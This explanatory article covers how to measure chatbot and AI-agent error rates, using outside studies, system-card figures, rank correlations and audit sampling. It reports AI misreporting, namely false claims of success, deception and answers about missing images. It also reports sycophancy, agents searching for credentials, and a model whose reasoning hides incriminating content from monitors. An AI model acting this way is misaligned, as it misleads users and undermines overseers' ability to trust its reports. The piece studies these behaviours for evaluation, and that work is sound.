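Other outside tests show how much accuracy depends on the subject. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news in 2026, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI used its own model as the grader, so that figure needs independent confirmation. The Open Data Institute checked models' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about British public services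 against official sources. Many answers were correct, but those to specialised questions were weaker, and the models almost never responded that they didn't know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

Professionals wrote or selected the questions in these studies. The results reflect real use more closely than SimpleQA results do, but without data on what users ask, they can't establish how often a typical user gets a false answer.

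### Answers that change from one day to the next

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

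TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* identifies the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the women's 2025 European title on some days and the women's 2022 title on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

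Another error would be hard for a user to spot. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included that day's arrivals. A grader using an answer key with a margin of a few per cent might well have marked the figure correct.

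A test on a single day catches some errors only by luck. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 49 days out of 70. It might have a 70% chance of being right on every attempt, or it might have been right for 49 days until an update broke something. The average is the same, but the causes and remedies differ. Asking the question five times each day would help to distinguish the two cases, because chance would also make answers differ within a day. A change that lasts from one day to the next suggests a new model, a new search index or a changed web page.

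Publishing the correct answer can also change a test's result. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims its reporters were checking, just before it published their articles. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. When it repeated questions after publication, some chatbots gave corrected answers, often citing Full Fact's own articles. An evaluator who tests current facts should therefore save every system's answers before publishing the correct ones.

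### Measurements of agents at work

For GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI estimated how coding agents behave by using 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation, then had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each write a new one in the production harness while a language model simulated the tools. A monitor labelled misaligned behaviour, including overstated confidence and false claims of success.

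The monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. The flags cover actions such as searching for credentials as well as false statements, and they leave out honest mistakes, so these percentages aren't factual error rates.

The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that work inside the company differs from customers' work. Because the simulation covers only one turn, it can't show whether an error is discovered a week later.

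A company that already uses agents can collect better evidence from three kinds of record, though each needs interpretation.

| Record | What it can reveal | What distorts the count |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in review | False assumptions visible in the finished work | Reviewers check less carefully once they trust the agent |
| Rolled-back changes | Errors that caused trouble after approval | People also undo sound changes when plans change |
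| User corrections | Misread instructions and wrong facts | A "correction" may contain information that the agent never had |

Someone has to decide whether a false statement or assumption caused each rollback. Rollbacks also need to be counted over a fixed period after each change. If one agent has been in use for a year and another for a month, the newer one will have fewer rollbacks partly because its errors have had less time to surface. Counting only changes rolled back within 30 days makes the two agents comparable, and a second count at 90 days shows how many rollbacks the first count missed.

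### Testing whether a benchmark predicts errors

To test whether benchmark scores predict errors in real use, an evaluator needs the scores of several systems and their error rates on the same sample of real requests. Chat systems can all answer copies of the same requests. An agent's task may depend on files and accounts that have since changed, so it is often better to assign new tasks to the agents at random.

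OpenAI's GPT-5 card contains enough data for a small example.

| Model | SimpleQA questions answered wrongly, no search | Wrong claims on production-like prompts | Responses with a major error on those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

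τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

SimpleQA scores rank five of the six pairs of models in the same order as the rate of wrong claims, so Kendall's τ is 0.67. For the rate of responses with a major error, four pairs match and τ is 0.33. These results are weak evidence that SimpleQA predicts either error rate, because a random ordering of four models would match at least five pairs one time in six.

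The gaps between models match less well. On SimpleQA, o3 and gpt-5-main are one point apart, but gpt-5-main had about half as many responses with a major error in the production-like test. One way to test whether SimpleQA predicts the size of these gaps is to fit a line to the older models' results and predict the next model's error rate before measuring it. A line fitted to the other three models gives a predicted error rate of 9.8% of claims for gpt-5-thinking, more than twice the actual 4.5%. Three points are too few for a reliable fit, and SimpleQA was run without search while the production-like test allowed it. Still, a buyer who used SimpleQA this way would have badly underestimated how much switching to gpt-5-thinking would reduce errors.

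Newer models tend to do better on most tests, so almost any benchmark will seem to predict errors in real use if the sample mixes old and new models. A useful benchmark should also predict differences in error rates between models of about the same age.

The GPT-5.2 card allows another check. It gives the rates at which two models deceived users, both in real traffic and in offline tests.

| Measurement | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
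|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Deception in real traffic fell by almost four-fifths, but results on three offline tests got worse. Among the offline tests, only the one using prompts modelled on earlier traffic showed a similarly large fall. OpenAI explains that instructions such as "Only output an integer" led GPT-5.2 to answer questions about images it didn't have. Few chat users may write such prompts, but software that reads scanned invoices may require a number every time. For that software, the 88.8% deception rate on the missing-image test could be a better warning than the 1.6% rate in real traffic.

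The production figures come from monitors that read the models' reasoning in large samples of traffic from pre-release trials. Deception here includes invented facts, invented citations and false reports about tools, but not honest mistakes. A lower rate could also mean that less of a model's deception shows in its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information, so comparisons with newer models need a check that doesn't rely on the models' reasoning.

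Offline tests can predict a model's behavior in real use well when their prompts resemble that use. On conversations chosen to resemble production traffic, gpt-5-main's score for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for those on the free plan and 75% for paying customers. This is only one comparison, and it measures sycophancy rather than factual error, but it suggests that using realistic prompts matters more than having a large number of questions.

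### Why complaints undercount errors

An error gets into a complaint log only if somebody notices it and then reports it. If a system makes E errors, the expected number in the log is

reported errors = E·d·q

where d is the chance that someone or something notices an error and q the chance that it is recorded once noticed. Both vary with the kind of work, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Kind of error | Errors made | Noticed (d) | Recorded once noticed (q) | In the log |
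|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's command fails | 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 950 |
| Agent enters a wrong value that the tool accepts | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Chat answer in the user's own field | 1,000 | 60% | 5% | 30 |
| Chat answer on an unfamiliar subject | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The log contains 30 times as many agent errors as chat errors, although the agent and the chat system each made 2,000. Harnesses record failed commands automatically, but chat users have to take the trouble to report an error. The agent's log is also misleading because most of its entries are failed commands that the agent may have corrected a step later. Wrong values do more harm but make up less than a tenth of the entries.

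User complaints about chat systems over-represent errors that users can recognise. A user is more likely to report an answer that names the wrong prime minister than one that misstates a threshold in a medical guideline. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that holds more widely, some of the worst answers will produce few complaints.

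Test sets built from reported errors, like questions filtered for difficulty, put the model that made the errors at a disadvantage, which can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one are each wrong on 5% of requests, but their errors are unrelated. On a set made up only of the old model's persistent errors, the old model gets everything wrong and the new one gets about 5% wrong, so the new model looks 20 times better even though the two are equally accurate. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from users of its earlier models, so the same effect may account for part of Astra's advantage. Such a set is still a good way to check that known errors don't return, which is why OpenAI separately measures whether a model repeats the flagged error.

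### Auditing the quiet cases

To estimate the true error rate, an evaluator has to check requests that nobody complained about. A company that handles 100,000 requests in a month could sort them into those with a complaint, those with an indirect sign of trouble (such as a rephrased question or a reversed change), and those with neither. It could then check a random sample from each group.

| Group | Requests | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
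|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 500 | 50 | 40 | 400 |
| Indirect sign of trouble | 4,500 | 100 | 20 | 900 |
| Quiet | 95,000 | 600 | 18 | 2,850 |

The estimated error rate is 4,150 in 100,000, or about 4.2%, with a margin of about 1.3 percentage points either way. Counting only complaints would have given 0.4%, so a company that checks only complaints will miss about nine-tenths of its errors. More than two-thirds of the errors are in the quiet group, even though only 3% of its requests went wrong, so most of the checking should go there.

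The checker needs other evidence to judge a case in which the user reported no error, because rereading it for something odd only repeats what the user has already done. In chat, the checker looks up the claims in independent sources. For an agent, the checker compares the files or accounts with what the user asked for, and the closing message with the record of the run. The company should save web pages and records from the day of the request, because a correct answer may look wrong after the facts change.

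Chat and agentic work need separate samples. Within the agentic sample, payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should form their own group. Cases where feedback arrives late need a second review after a month or two. If that review raises the error count from 18 to 27, an audit on the day of the request misses at least a third of the errors, and the company should either wait before judging a new system or correct its early figures upwards.
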